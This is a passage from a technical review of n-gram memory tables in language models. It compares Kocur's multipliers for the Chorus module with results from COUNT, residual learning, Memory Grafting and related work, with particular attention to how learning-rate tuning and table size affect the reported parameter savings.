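The tables belong to Chorus, an n-gram module that Stephen Chung and Wenyu Du published the same month. It uses one set of tables for the network's input and for half of its layers. At each token, it works as follows:

1. Look up the bigram and the trigram that end at this token, each in two tables. The row number comes from the remainder hash described earlier, with tables of slightly different lengths.
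2. Join the four rows into one vector, and add a row from a fifth table, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary.
3. Multiply the result by a gate between 0 and 1, computed from the embeddings of the last three tokens, and blend it with the results at the three positions before.
4. Add this vector to the token's embedding at the input.
5. In every second layer, add it again to the vectors that attention carries from one position to another. A second gate, which depends on the hidden state, controls how much gets through.

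*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* reports no consistent benefit from dividing a table's parameters among several layers. Chorus does not need to divide them because every layer receives the same rows. The tables start at zero, so a hybrid begins training as the same network as the plain model.

The number of rows is adjustable. In the main comparison, the module has 1.09 times as many parameters as the backbone. Kocur calls this setup "equal-size tables".

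### Reading off an equivalent size

The hybrid with a backbone of 47 million parameters reaches a loss of 3.2337 nats. The plain model of 47 million reaches 3.2831, and the next one up, with 107 million, reaches 3.1257. The hybrid lies between the two, and its equivalent size follows in four steps:

1. The hybrid gains 3.2831 − 3.2337 = 0.0494 nats over the plain model of the same size.
2. The two plain models are 3.2831 − 3.1257 = 0.1574 nats apart, so the hybrid has covered 0.0494/0.1574, or 31.4%, of the distance.
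3. The larger plain model is 2.27 times the size of the smaller one (106.9 million against 47.1 million). On a logarithmic axis, 31.4% of the way is a factor of 2.27^0.314, or 1.29.
4. The equivalent size is 1.29 × 47.1 million, or about 61 million parameters.

The multiplier is thus 1.29. The module adds 51 million parameters and does the work of 14 million in the backbone, so each added parameter replaces 0.27 of a backbone parameter. Kocur gives the same reading for all five sizes:

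| Backbone | Gain in nats | Multiplier | Backbone parameters replaced per added parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 0.071 | 1.34 | 0.31 |
| 47 million | 0.049 | 1.29 | 0.27 |
| 107 million | 0.029 | 1.20 | 0.19 |
| 204 million | 0.023 | 1.18 | 0.17 |
| 349 million | 0.017 | 1.16 | 0.14 |

The gain in nats for the largest backbone is a quarter of the gain for the smallest. The multiplier falls much less, because the plain models' loss curve also flattens, but it is small at every backbone size. A table parameter never replaces more than about a third of a backbone parameter, so a plain model reaches a lower loss with the same total number of parameters.

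These multipliers are accurate to a few hundredths. Repeating a run with a different random seed changes a multiplier by about that much, and so does interpolating between plain models with a smooth curve instead of straight lines. The smooth curve seems reliable. Fitted to the five smaller plain models, it predicted a loss of 2.8982 nats for the 550-million-parameter model before Kocur trained it, and the measured loss was 2.8976.

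### The effect of the learning rate

The multipliers would have been considerably higher if Kocur had trained all the networks with the same settings, as most comparisons do. The most important setting here is the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the parameters. A network trained with too low a rate has not learned all it could by the end of the run, and one trained with too high a rate overshoots.

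A single rate for both kinds of model looks fair, but it favours whichever kind happens to suit it. Kocur therefore searched for the best rate separately for plain models and hybrids at each size. The results for the 47-million backbone were:

| Learning rate, relative to the starting point | Plain model | Hybrid | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 3.363 | 3.272 | 0.092 |
| 1 | 3.330 | 3.253 | 0.077 |
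| 2 | 3.313 | 3.244 | 0.069 |
| 4 | 3.295 | 3.237 | 0.058 |
| 8 | 3.287 | **3.234** | 0.053 |
| 16 | **3.283** | 3.241 | 0.042 |
| 32 | 3.295 | 3.258 | 0.037 |

At the starting rate, the hybrid's gain is 0.077 nats and its multiplier is 1.47. Both models improve at higher rates, the plain model by 0.047 nats and the hybrid by only 0.019, so the gain falls to 0.049 nats when each uses its best rate (in bold). Across the five sizes, searching for the best rate cut the gain by 34 to 54%.

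A shared rate can also make a table look worse than it is. At 16 times the starting rate, which is best for the plain model, the hybrid gains only 0.042 nats because that rate is too high for it. So when a study uses one recipe for both, the comparison is biased toward whichever model the recipe suits better.

The tables have their own learning rate, which Kocur kept fixed in the main comparison. Cutting it to a third in later runs raised the multipliers by 0.02 to 0.07. Kocur also cites Hu, Gu and colleagues, who added n-gram tables to an already trained network of 600 million parameters. They saw no gain when the tables used the network's learning rate, so they had to train them at fifty times that rate.

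### Larger tables

Table parameters need almost no computation, so there is little reason to stop at a table the size of the backbone. The largest hybrids that Kocur trained at each size were:

| Backbone | Total parameters | Equivalent size | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 356 million | 31 million | 1.97 |
| 47 million | 1,071 million | 81 million | 1.72 |
| 107 million | 1,131 million | 158 million | 1.48 |
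| 204 million | 1,229 million | 274 million | 1.34 |

The 47-million hybrid has 1.07 billion parameters in total and a loss of 3.179 nats. The plain 107-million model has a tenth as many parameters and a lower loss of 3.126 nats. The table closes about two thirds of the gap in loss between the two plain models, but each table parameter now replaces only 0.03 of a backbone parameter.

For this backbone, making the equal-size tables four times as large lowers the loss by 0.025 nats, and another fivefold increase lowers it by 0.029. Both are about 0.042 nats per tenfold increase. If this rate held, matching the plain 107-million-parameter model would take a further increase of nearly twenty times. The table would then have about 20 billion parameters, replacing 60 million in the backbone. It could easily need to be larger, since a corpus of this size may not contain enough useful bigrams and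 trigrams to fill it.

Whether this is a bad trade depends on how much memory the parameters take up. Kocur found that storing each number in the tables with four bits instead of sixteen raises the loss by only about 0.002 nats. The largest tables for the 47-million backbone then take up 524 megabytes, which fits comfortably on a phone.

### How much the n-gram rows contribute

Not everything in Chorus is an n-gram table. The gates, the projections into the attention layers and the table with one row per token make up what Kocur calls the fixed part, because its size depends only on the backbone. For the 47-million backbone it has 8.3 million parameters. Kocur also trained models with the fixed part alone:

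| 47-million backbone | Gain at the starting rate | Gain at the best rates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed part alone | 0.038 | 0.012 |
| Added by the n-gram rows | 0.039 | 0.038 |
| Whole module | 0.077 | 0.049 |

At the starting learning rate, half of the gain does not come from n-grams. Better learning rates remove most of that half but barely change what the n-gram rows contribute. It seems the fixed part mainly made up for a learning rate that was too low, while the n-gram rows supply something a well-trained plain model lacks.

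This also affects the trend with size. The fixed part makes up 25% of the added parameters for the smallest backbone but only 9% for the largest, and it helps the smallest most. One way to remove its effect is to divide the equivalent size of the whole hybrid by the equivalent size of the model with only the fixed part. The n-gram rows then have a multiplier of their own, which is 1.22 for the two smallest backbones, 1.19 for the 107-million one and 1.15 for the 204-million one. It still falls, but more gently than that of the whole module. (Except with the 47-million backbone, Kocur tried the fixed part at only one learning rate, so these figures are rougher than the others.)

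### Vocabulary, facts and training speed

With the 8,000-token vocabulary in these experiments, a token averages between three and four bytes, so a trigram covers about ten characters, often less than two words. Large models have much bigger vocabularies (DeepSeek's has about 129,000 tokens). When Kocur increased the vocabulary from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens at the starting learning rate, the gain of the 47-million-parameter hybrid fell from 0.033 to 0.018 bits per byte, and the multiplier fell from 1.48 to 1.23.

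Part of this drop occurs because Kocur kept the module's size constant. A larger vocabulary needs a larger table of single tokens, which left fewer rows for bigrams and trigrams. When Kocur restored those rows, the gain with 64,000 tokens rose to 0.024, still well below the gain with 8,000. The rest of the drop is probably because a large vocabulary already has entries for many whole words that the table would otherwise have to recognise from pieces. But for the 349-million-parameter backbone, going from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens barely changed the gain, so it is hard to say how a vocabulary of 100,000 would affect a much larger network.

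Kocur also gave the models a quiz of 688 questions about capitals, rivers, authors, dates and so on, in the spelling of the period. The hybrids did about as well as their equivalent size would suggest:

| Backbone | Hybrid | Plain, same size | Plain, same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 8.9% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| 47 million | 14.6% | 12.3% | 13.5% |
| 107 million | 21.1% | 16.1% | 18.0% |
| 204 million | 21.8% | 23.0% | 23.1% |
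| 349 million | 24.0% | 23.3% | 24.5% |

Only the 107-million hybrid stands out, and its result may be due to chance, because two plain models of that size that differed only in their random seed also got significantly different scores. With the n-gram rows set to zero, every hybrid scored between 4% and 7%, below a plain model of its size. As with Engram, training had put facts in the table that a plain model would have stored elsewhere.

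The practical benefit is a saving in computation, which is modest with equal-size tables. Each hybrid trained 10 to 14% slower than the plain model of the same size, but faster than a plain model with the same loss. That advantage was 11% for the smallest backbone and 3% for the largest, and the latter is within the variation of up to 3% between repeated runs of the same model. Larger tables increase the advantage because they lower the loss without slowing training much further. With its largest tables, the 47-million hybrid trained 33% faster than a plain model with the same loss. Kocur did not measure how fast the finished models run.

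### Larger claims for other memories

Other studies report much higher multipliers. *Over-Tokenized Transformer* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) added n-gram embeddings to the input of networks with 151 million, 400 million and one billion parameters. After 400 billion tokens of training each, the 400-million-parameter hybrid had the same training loss as the plain billion-parameter model, a multiplier of 2.5, and had used less than half the computation.

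Much of the difference from Kocur's results comes from the size of the table, which has 12.8 million rows. If each row has 1,024 numbers, a plausible width for a network of this size, the table holds 13 billion parameters, or 33 times as many as the backbone. Together they replace 600 million backbone parameters, so each table parameter replaces about 0.05 of a backbone parameter. This is not far from the 0.03 that Kocur found for the largest tables on the 47-million backbone. Very large tables are therefore roughly as inefficient per parameter in both studies, and the headline figures differ mainly because Huang and colleagues used more table parameters.

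They also found a similar pattern of diminishing returns. In a mixture of experts with 1.3 billion parameters, a simple bigram table with m rows gave a training loss of

L = 2.6754 − 0.0256 · log₁₀ m

so every tenfold increase in rows lowers the loss by 0.026 nats. Lowering it by 0.1 nats would take about 8,000 times as many rows.

The gain also depended on how bigrams were assigned to rows. In a shorter run, a table of 3.2 million rows lowered the loss by 0.036 nats. Huang and colleagues then made the number of rows an exact multiple of the vocabulary size. With the remainder hash, each row then still identifies the current token exactly but places the previous token in one of only 64 groups. The number of parameters was almost the same, but the gain fell to 0.012 nats, so most of the benefit depended on telling bigrams apart.

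The multiplier of 2.5 is uncertain for two reasons. First, it is based on training loss. In the 1.3-billion-parameter mixture of experts, a table of the same length lowered training loss by 0.082 nats but loss on held-out web text by only 0.062. Second, Huang and colleagues trained the hybrids with the plain models' settings and describe no separate search for learning rates. In Kocur's experiments, tuning cut the gain from the largest tables by 27 to 36%, and a 30% cut would reduce a multiplier of 2.5 to about 1.9. But Kocur's starting rate was far too low for the plain models, whereas Huang and colleagues used settings from the plain models' developers, who may have chosen them well. In that case, separate tuning could even have helped the hybrid.

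Yu et al., in *Scaling Embedding Layers in Language Models* (2025), claimed a parameter saving of similar size. Alongside the main network, a second network learns to produce a vector for each of many frequent n-grams. After training, a program computes all the vectors once and stores them outside the graphics processor, so the second network is no longer needed. With 10 million stored n-grams, a main network of 1.3 billion parameters matched a plain model of 1.9 billion. With a billion stored n-grams, a main network of one billion parameters beat the same plain model, while using about half the computation and graphics memory to produce text.

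That comparison does not control for training compute or storage. The second network also needs training, and a billion vectors of a thousand or more numbers each would contain over a trillion numbers. Training adjusts the network that produces these numbers rather than each number separately, so they are not parameters in the usual sense. Such a network can give n-grams with similar wording similar vectors, which a hashed table cannot, so part of the gain may come from computation the network does in advance.

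In their own experiments with Chorus, Chung and Du used larger tables than Kocur did. According to Kocur, they attached tables of 20 million to 9.6 billion parameters to a backbone of 21 million, so the largest table had more than 450 times as many parameters as the network. Larger tables helped in these experiments too. But Chung and Du tried only two other backbones, of 17 and 133 million parameters, with one table size each, so it is hard to tell from their results how the benefit changes as the backbone grows.

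None of these three studies tuned the rates separately at every size. As of November 2026, Kocur knew of no earlier work that had done so for both plain models and hybrids with a learned n-gram memory. Magnusson and colleagues, who report their gains as computation saved, also used one training recipe for both kinds of model.

*Memory Layers at Scale* (2024), by Berges, Oğuz and colleagues, describes a different kind of memory with an even stronger claim. Models with this memory outperformed plain ones that used more than twice as much computation. The memory replaces the feed-forward step in a layer and holds millions of pairs of vectors, a key and a value, all of them learned in training. The module takes these steps at each token:

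1. Compare the hidden state, q, with all the keys and pick the k that match best.
2. Turn the k match scores into weights that add up to 1, with higher scores getting more weight.
3. Return the weighted average of the corresponding values.

The comparison gave the plain models more computation and the memory models more stored parameters. Kocur's statement about tuning covers only n-gram memories, so it does not settle whether each kind of model had its own best rate here. More importantly, a memory layer differs from an n-gram table because it looks up entries by hidden state, as Lngram does, rather than by word sequence. Its success is good evidence that stored parameters can replace computation, but it does not show that word sequences are enough as keys.

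### Whether the multiplier falls as backbones grow

The second view predicts that the multiplier falls towards 1 in large networks. Kocur's results suggest that it does, and the multiplier still falls after several changes to the experiment. The table below gives multipliers for equal-size N-gram tables.

| Backbone | Main result | With a lower learning rate for the tables | Only on text with no 13-token sequence from the corpus |
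|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 1.34 | 1.36 | 1.31 |
| 47 million | 1.29 | 1.32 | 1.26 |
| 107 million | 1.20 | 1.27 | 1.16 |
| 204 million | 1.18 | 1.22 | 1.12 |
| 349 million | 1.16 | 1.20 | 1.10 |

For the last column, Kocur compared each of the 8,192 held-out passages, which are 1,024 tokens long, with the whole training corpus. Only 1,390 shared no 13-token sequence with it. On these, the smallest hybrid kept about 90% of its gain and the largest about 65%. So repeated text accounts for little of the gain in small networks but a good part of it in the largest, and without it the multiplier falls faster as networks grow. But the passages without repetition may differ in subject or style, which could explain some of the difference.

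Another possible explanation for the fall is that the larger backbones were less fully trained. Every network read the same 1.34 billion tokens, which is 85 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 3.8 for the largest. To check this, Kocur measured the models after half as much training and compared pairs with a similar number of tokens per parameter. The larger backbone still had the lower multiplier in all three pairs. The multiplier was 1.34 for the 47-million-parameter backbone after half a run and 1.21 for the 107-million-parameter one after a full run. In the other two pairs, it fell from 1.25 to 1.19 and from 1.24 to 1.17.

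There is also some independent support. AI agents working on rStation, a website that publishes their research, had estimated multipliers of about 1.3 for a backbone of 26 million parameters and 1.2 for one of 135 million. They used a different table design and one fixed training recipe.

But the multiplier's fall is clear only between the smaller sizes. From 107 to 349 million parameters, it drops from 1.20 to 1.16, a difference that a change of random seed could produce. The multiplier at 349 million also depends on the 550-million plain model, which Kocur trained at only two learning rates. A better learning rate for that model would lower the multiplier further.

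The results of Huang and colleagues point the other way. In their plain-text experiments, the gain in nats was about the same at 151 million, 400 million and one billion parameters. The gain was also similar across two mixtures of experts. The table lowered the training loss by 0.082 nats in the one with 1.3 billion parameters and by 0.076 nats in the one with 7 billion. Kocur's method, counting total parameters, gives the smaller mixture a multiplier of 1.74. The larger mixture's multiplier has to be extrapolated, because there is no larger plain model to compare it with. Extending the same line gives 1.67, and a curve that flattens would give a higher figure. So the multiplier fell little, if at all, even though the table was ten times the size of the smaller network and less than four times the size of the larger one.

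Training length could explain why the two studies disagree. Huang and colleagues trained on hundreds of times as much text as Kocur, and the advantage they measured in the billion-parameter network grew from 0.12 nats after 400 billion tokens to 0.14 after a trillion. A rare trigram that appears once in Kocur's training run could appear hundreds of times in theirs, so the table might learn a useful vector for it. But doubling the length of Kocur's runs barely changed the multipliers of the two smallest backbones (from 1.34 to 1.33 and from 1.30 to 1.28). The other obvious possible explanation is the learning rate, which Huang and colleagues did not tune separately.

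For learned bigram and trigram tables that grow with the backbone, the multiplier probably shrinks as the backbone grows from 16 to 107 million parameters. Above that size, the best-controlled study goes only to 349 million parameters. It used one corpus of old Polish, one module that Kocur rewrote with small changes, and at most a few runs per model. Multipliers of 1.2 to 2.5 are also far below the 10 that a 100-million-parameter backbone would need to match a billion-parameter model.

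The large Chinese models do not settle the matter either, because their makers tested a different question. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026), for example, compares n-gram tables with additional experts at the same total number of parameters. A decisive experiment would repeat Kocur's at a larger scale. Researchers would train plain models of about 1, 3, 10 and 20 billion parameters, then use the three smaller sizes as backbones for hybrids, pairing each backbone once with a table of its own size and once with a table ten times as large. All the models would use a vocabulary of at least 100,000 tokens and read the same number of tokens per parameter. The researchers would tune the learning rates separately for the plain models, the hybrids' backbones and the tables, repeat the main runs with several seeds, and measure loss on text that shares no long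 sequences with the corpus. If the multiplier for equal-size tables were still 1.2 with the 10-billion backbone, the table would replace 2 billion network parameters. If it were 1.02, the table would replace only 200 million, which would settle the question raised by the second view.

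## Whether corpus statistics or added parameters do the work

Attaching a learned table to a network gives it information about which phrase it has just read, but also adds millions or billions of trainable parameters. Training doesn't have to fill the table's rows with what usually follows each phrase. So when Chorus or Engram lowers the loss, that doesn't show that memorised statistics are what larger models have and smaller ones lack. Other trainable storage might have helped as much. Part of the gain may also come from the components around the table, since Kocur traced about a quarter of one Chorus hybrid's gain to parts that hold no n-grams.

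Extra parameters are not enough by themselves, though. When Huang and colleagues kept a table's size almost the same but made most bigrams indistinguishable, two thirds of the gain disappeared. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes two networks that barely used their hashed n-gram tables, which had 1.8 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. Both networks learned to keep the gates almost shut, with an average gate of at most 0.014 by the end of training. The developers removed the tables before release because doing so barely affected performance. The report points to collisions, since each table had about 1.7 million rows for all the bigrams or trigrams in 805 billion tokens. The tables' learning rate, only twice the network's, may also have been too low.

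A table therefore has to hold distinct information about n-grams, but not necessarily about what comes next. A count table helps separate the two because training never changes its contents.

### How COUNT works

Magnusson and colleagues designed COUNT, a hybrid that feeds corpus counts into the network at its input. They prepare the table before training starts:

1. Count the sequences of up to six tokens in Dolma 3, an open corpus of about six trillion tokens.
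2. Discard the rare ones. The largest table keeps only histories that occur at least 265 times.
3. For each remaining history, store the 32 most frequent next tokens with their stupid-backoff scores.

The hybrid then does the following at each token:

4. Find the stored histories that match the end of the text so far, up to six of different lengths, and take the top eight continuations of each.
5. Multiply each continuation's output vector by its score, add up the results for each history, and average over the histories.
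6. Add this average to the current token's embedding, rescale the sum and pass it to the first layer.

The network already has the output vectors used in step 5, one for every token in the vocabulary. A transformer compares its final hidden state with all of them and gives the most probability to the tokens whose vectors match best. The average from step 5 resembles the output vectors of the tokens that the counts favour.

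Here is an invented case for the history "a cup of", with three continuations and vectors of only two numbers. (The largest network's vectors have 2,048.)

| Continuation | Score | Output vector | Score × vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.5 | (2, 1) | (1.0, 0.5) |
| coffee | 0.3 | (2, 0) | (0.6, 0) |
| sugar | 0.1 | (0, 3) | (0, 0.3) |
| Sum | | | (1.6, 0.8) |

Suppose the shorter histories "cup of" and "of" give (1.2, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.4). Averaging these with the vector for the longer history gives (1.0, 0.6), which the hybrid adds to the embedding of "of".

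"Tea" and "coffee" have similar output vectors, so the sum represents a hot drink more than it represents any single word. "A mug of" has its own row in the table, but it produces a similar vector because mostly the same words follow it. A hashed table would have to learn this similarity separately for each phrase. The history still has to match word for word, so COUNT only partly solves the problem of paraphrase.

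The table contains only counts and uses the network's vectors, so it has no learned parameters. The rescaling in step 6 has a few thousand learned parameters.

### How much computation the counts save

Magnusson and colleagues trained plain models and hybrids with seven backbone sizes, from 60 million to about a billion parameters, on 10, 20 and 40 tokens per parameter. The three smallest backbones used a 17-gigabyte table. The other four used a 797-gigabyte table, which filled the servers' main memory.

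They fitted a scaling law to each kind of model and compared the lowest loss each could reach with the same computation. A plain model needs 46 to 89% more computation to match the hybrid's loss on ordinary text. It needs only 6 to 56% more to match the hybrid's task loss, which is the bits per byte of the correct answers to test questions.

Judged by loss on ordinary text, the billion-parameter network matches a plain model trained with 57% more computation. If the best model size grows as the square root of computation, so that size and training text increase by the same factor, that plain model has √1.57, or about 1.25, times as many parameters.

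That plain model also reads 1.25 times as much text, whereas Kocur's multipliers compare models that read the same amount. Based on the scaling-law constants given earlier, the plain model would need to be about 1.6 times as large to catch up through size alone. That 1.6 is the figure that should be compared with Kocur's multipliers, which were at most 1.34 with equal-size tables and 1.97 with the largest.

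Some corrections would lower these estimates. COUNT trains about 7% more slowly than a plain model with the large table, so the saving in time is closer to 46% than 57%. Both kinds of model also used the same learning rates, which favoured the hybrids in Kocur's experiments. Finally, the plain models did not have the rescaling from step 6. Rescaling harmed plain models at the two largest sizes but helped at the smallest, so the estimated savings for the smallest hybrids are probably a little too high.

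The table is far larger than the network parameters it replaces. A multiplier between 1.25 and 1.6 means it replaces about 320 to 770 million parameters, or 0.6 to 1.5 gigabytes at two bytes each. The table therefore takes up 500 to 1,250 bytes for each byte of network it replaces. This can still be worthwhile, because main memory is much cheaper than memory on a graphics processor and servers often have plenty to spare.

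A more serious problem for this question is that COUNT separates the effect of corpus statistics from that of added parameters, but not from that of added data. The largest network was trained on at most 51 billion tokens, while the table summarises more than a hundred times as many. A history that just passes the cut-off of 265 occurrences appears about once in 23 billion tokens. The training text of a billion-parameter network, at 20 tokens per parameter, would contain it about once, while the table has counts from all 265 occurrences. All the general-purpose tables come from the full corpus, so the experiments can't show how much of the gain would remain if the table and the network had used the same text.

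### Counts from the network's own training text

An older experiment avoids that problem. In *N-gram Is Back*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to learn only what a five-gram model fails to capture, an approach they call residual learning. They trained both models on the same 100 million words of Wikipedia.

A network normally gives each possible next token a score, s, and turns the scores into probabilities by taking their exponentials and dividing by the total. Li and colleagues multiply by the five-gram probability before dividing:

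p(w) = exp(s_w) · P(w)^α / Z

Here P(w) is the five-gram probability of the token w, α sets its weight, and Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose α is 1 and the five-gram model gives "tea" 0.6, "coffee" 0.3 and "cocoa" 0.1. If the network gives all three the same score, these probabilities don't change. If the café ran out of tea earlier in the text, the network can give "tea" a score of −3 and the others 0. The probabilities then become 0.07, 0.70 and 0.23. Because the five-gram model is included during training, the network only has to learn such corrections.

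| Model | Perplexity alone | With residual learning |
|---|---|---|
| Five-gram model | 116.4 | |
| Network of 185 million parameters | 22.2 | 21.3 |
| Network of 247 million parameters | 18.9 | 18.2 |

Both networks gained about 0.04 nats per word without new text or new trained parameters, so the statistics themselves have some value, but not much. The nearest-neighbour datastore of Khandelwal and colleagues, which searches by hidden state, gained 0.15 nats on the same Wikipedia text with a network of the same size. Matching short exact sequences gave only about a quarter of that gain.

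The gain may also shrink as the network gets more text to learn from. Residual learning improved translation by an average of about half a BLEU point on four small datasets, but by only 0.15 points on a much larger one. BLEU measures similarity to human translations on a 100-point scale. On the small datasets, the best average came from reducing α to zero over the first 10,000 training steps. The finished translation models therefore used no counts, so the five-gram model helped with training but did not serve as a memory.

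### Why counts may work better at the input

Residual learning changes the final probabilities, as output mixing does, whereas COUNT is a form of input injection. Magnusson and colleagues compared changing the final probabilities with COUNT, using the same count tables. They combined the counts with the predictions of trained plain networks, either by a weighted average or by the multiplication that Li and colleagues use. Both methods improved general performance less than COUNT did.

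They then trained 190-million-parameter networks with each kind of output mixing from the start. The results were no better than when they added the counts to a finished network. This casts some doubt on the idea behind residual learning. If a network could use the capacity that the counts free up, training with them should have helped. Li and colleagues did not try multiplying the five-gram probabilities into a finished network, so their 0.04-nat gain may come simply from having the counts at test time.

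Input injection may do better because the network can correct a misleading count. Take the prompt "Tea and coffee keep Marta awake, so at bedtime she has a cup of". The counts still favour "tea" and "coffee". In a weighted average with a tenth of the weight on the table, "tea" gets a probability of at least 0.05, whatever probability the network assigns it. With COUNT, the misleading vector enters at the first layer, and later layers can combine it with the start of the sentence and discount it. Residual learning also allows corrections, but the network never receives the five-gram prediction as an input, so it has to learn when that prediction is likely to be wrong.

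COUNT averages over histories of up to six different lengths. For output mixing, Magnusson and colleagues used only the longest match, because shorter histories give noisier predictions and a network cannot correct them at that stage.

However, the comparison put output mixing at some disadvantage. The finished networks all used a fixed weight of 0.1, while infini-gram used a separate weight for its most reliable predictions and Bakhtin and colleagues chose a weight for each word. A badly chosen weight can greatly increase perplexity. When Li and colleagues averaged the probabilities of their five-gram model and their smaller network, perplexity rose from 22.2 to 60.2. By the bound on mixing losses given earlier, averaging with a finished network could only raise perplexity that much if the five-gram model had more than about half of the weight.

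The form in which counts enter the network also matters, and an unsuitable form can apparently do harm. Magnusson and colleagues trained billion-parameter hybrids that used the tokens' input embeddings in step 5 instead of their output vectors. With the same counts, these hybrids still had lower loss on ordinary text than the plain model, but they did worse on tasks.

### Counts compared with learned tables

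Magnusson and colleagues also trained hybrids with learned bigram and trigram tables, built with the method used in LongCat-Flash-Lite. About half of each hybrid's parameters were in its input embeddings and tables. For a given number of learned parameters, COUNT usually had the lowest loss.

This comparison makes sense for a developer who is short of GPU memory. It is less fair as a test of statistics against parameters, because it leaves out the size of the count table, which is 797 gigabytes, while the learned table for the same backbone is 2.2 gigabytes. The learned table also uses sequences of at most three tokens, and with a 190-million-parameter backbone, COUNT itself did worse with sequences of up to three tokens than with sequences of up to six.

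Using COUNT instead of a learned table saved little graphics memory at this scale. Training the billion-parameter network took up to 60.8 gibibytes per processor without a table, 61.0 with COUNT and 63.4 with the learned table. After training, a learned table can also be moved to main memory, and the model then generates text about as fast as it does with COUNT. The advantage of COUNT should grow with the size of the table, since a learned table of hundreds of gigabytes would be very expensive to train.

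### Changing the counts in a finished model

More direct evidence that the statistics matter comes from changing the tables while leaving every parameter alone. For the billion-parameter hybrid, Magnusson and colleagues built three more tables of about 80 gigabytes each, from mathematical, medical and legal texts. They combined each specialist table's scores with those of the general table, giving the specialist table a quarter of the weight.

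Average task loss fell in all three fields, more clearly in mathematics and law than in medicine, where the results were mixed. Average accuracy rose only in mathematics and law. The changes were small, but similar in size to the general table's original improvement over the plain model, a reduction of 0.010 bits per byte. The new counts must be responsible, because nothing else changed. But the researchers chose the weight of a quarter after seeing these results, so the benefit on new tests may be smaller.

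Li and colleagues had earlier switched five-gram models in a similar way. They trained one network on a mixture of software manuals, translations of the Koran, laws, medical texts and film subtitles, with a separate five-gram model for each. The network combined with the matching five-gram model had an average perplexity of 35.3, compared with 40.9 for a plain network and 34.4 for copies of the plain network fine-tuned on each field. Part of the gain over the plain network comes from choosing the five-gram model by field, which gives the combined model information that the plain network lacks.

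Shrinking COUNT's table reduces performance surprisingly little. The billion-parameter hybrid trained with a 797-gigabyte table, and its performance declined gradually as the researchers substituted tables of 459, 142, 68 and 17 gigabytes. With a table less than a tenth of the original size, it still beat the plain model. The smaller tables mostly leave out rarer sequences, so a good part of the gain must come from fairly common ones, contrary to what the long-tail argument would suggest.

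The hybrid was more sensitive to changes in format. With the original table, it lost most of its gain when given far more or far fewer than the eight continuations or six histories used in training. The network had learned to interpret one kind of summary, so part of the gain comes from its own parameters, even though the table has none.

### A table with shuffled continuations

Each history produces its own vector, so these experiments don't rule out that a network uses the vector merely to identify the preceding phrase, as it might use a row in a learned table. The vector could be useful for this even if the continuations it was built from were wrong.

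A shuffled table would test this. Each history would receive the continuations and scores of another random history of the same length, so "a cup of" might get those of "in front of". A network trained from scratch with this table would have the same amount of memory in the same format, and nearly every history would still have its own vector, but the predictions would be false. Any remaining gain would come from labelling phrases, and the rest of COUNT's gain from the statistics. A second run, with counts taken only from the backbone's training text, would show how much the additional data contributes. Magnusson and colleagues report neither run, and nobody else seems to have published a shuffled control for a count table.

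The nearest equivalent is an experiment in *Memory Grafting* (Cheng, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which fills an n-gram table with vectors from a larger, pretrained model. The researchers run the larger model on each of three million frequent sequences of two to four tokens and store its hidden state at the last token. The table stays fixed while a smaller model trains. A learned Engram table handles all other sequences.

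In one comparison, they kept the sequences, the training text and the small network the same and changed only the layer from which the stored vectors came. Vectors from around the sixth layer lowered the loss most. Those from deeper layers could make it higher than with an ordinary Engram table. The choice of larger model also mattered:

| Small network of 0.92 billion trained parameters | Average score on nine tests |
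|---|---|
| Mixture of experts without a table | 45.6 |
| With an Engram table | 45.0 |
| With vectors from GLM-4.7-Flash | 45.8 |
| With vectors from DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 46.4 |
| With vectors from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 47.0 |

All five networks have about the same number of trained parameters, so a table's content matters as well as its presence. But this content is the processed knowledge of a much larger model and may include far more than how often one word follows another.

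### Adding a memory to a finished network

In *Augmenting Pretrained Language Models with N-gram Embeddings through Incremental Training*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) added an Engram table to Qwen3-0.6B, a small network that had already been trained. They then trained both the table and the network on questions about telecommunications mixed with general text. Telecommunications suits an n-gram table because it is full of product names and error codes that span several tokens.

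| Model | Telecom, English | Telecom, Chinese | MMLU | BIG-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 31.5 | 12.7 | 48.3 | 41.8 |
| Further training without a table | 36.6 | 18.8 | 48.9 | 45.1 |
| Further training with a table | 42.0 | 23.2 | 42.2 | 39.8 |
| The same model with its table off | 27.9 | 13.4 | 49.7 | 44.4 |

The table improved the telecom scores but lowered scores on the two general tests, MMLU and BIG-bench, below the original network's. Switching the table off reversed both effects. The new knowledge was therefore mostly in the table, and the gate failed to stop the table from affecting answers to unrelated questions.

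This experiment does not control for the original confound, the number of added parameters. The table added many blank parameters, while the comparison model without a table gained none. With the same number of parameters added in another form, the model might have learned the telecom material equally well.

In *TF-Engram*, Ma and colleagues (2026) did include a comparison of this kind. They collected phrases from large corpora, converted them to vectors with a separate text encoder, and supplied these vectors to the same Qwen3 network without training it. The average score on ten tests rose from 57.6 to 59.4. With a matching number of parameters, LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of additional parameters, scored lower. As in *Memory Grafting*, though, the vectors contain what another model has learned, not just counts.

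Even a memory with no outside knowledge can apparently raise test scores. In *NGM*, Qu, Dong and colleagues (2026) average the network's own embeddings of the last two tokens, and separately those of the last three. At two of the network's layers, they add a small multiple of each average to the hidden state if the two vectors point in broadly the same direction. The method uses no corpus, counts, new parameters or training.

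Qu and colleagues tried drawing attention to the latest phrase in six models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each model's average score on ten tests rose by 1.0 to 1.7 points. If these gains are real, a rise of a point or two after adding an n-gram memory is weak evidence that corpus statistics are responsible.

The reported gains are open to doubt because the models chose their words partly at random, so scores vary from run to run. The published results average three runs with the module and show how much those runs varied, but they don't show the variation for the models without it. The largest gain was 6.6 points, on a set of difficult science questions where repeated runs with the module typically differed by about two points.

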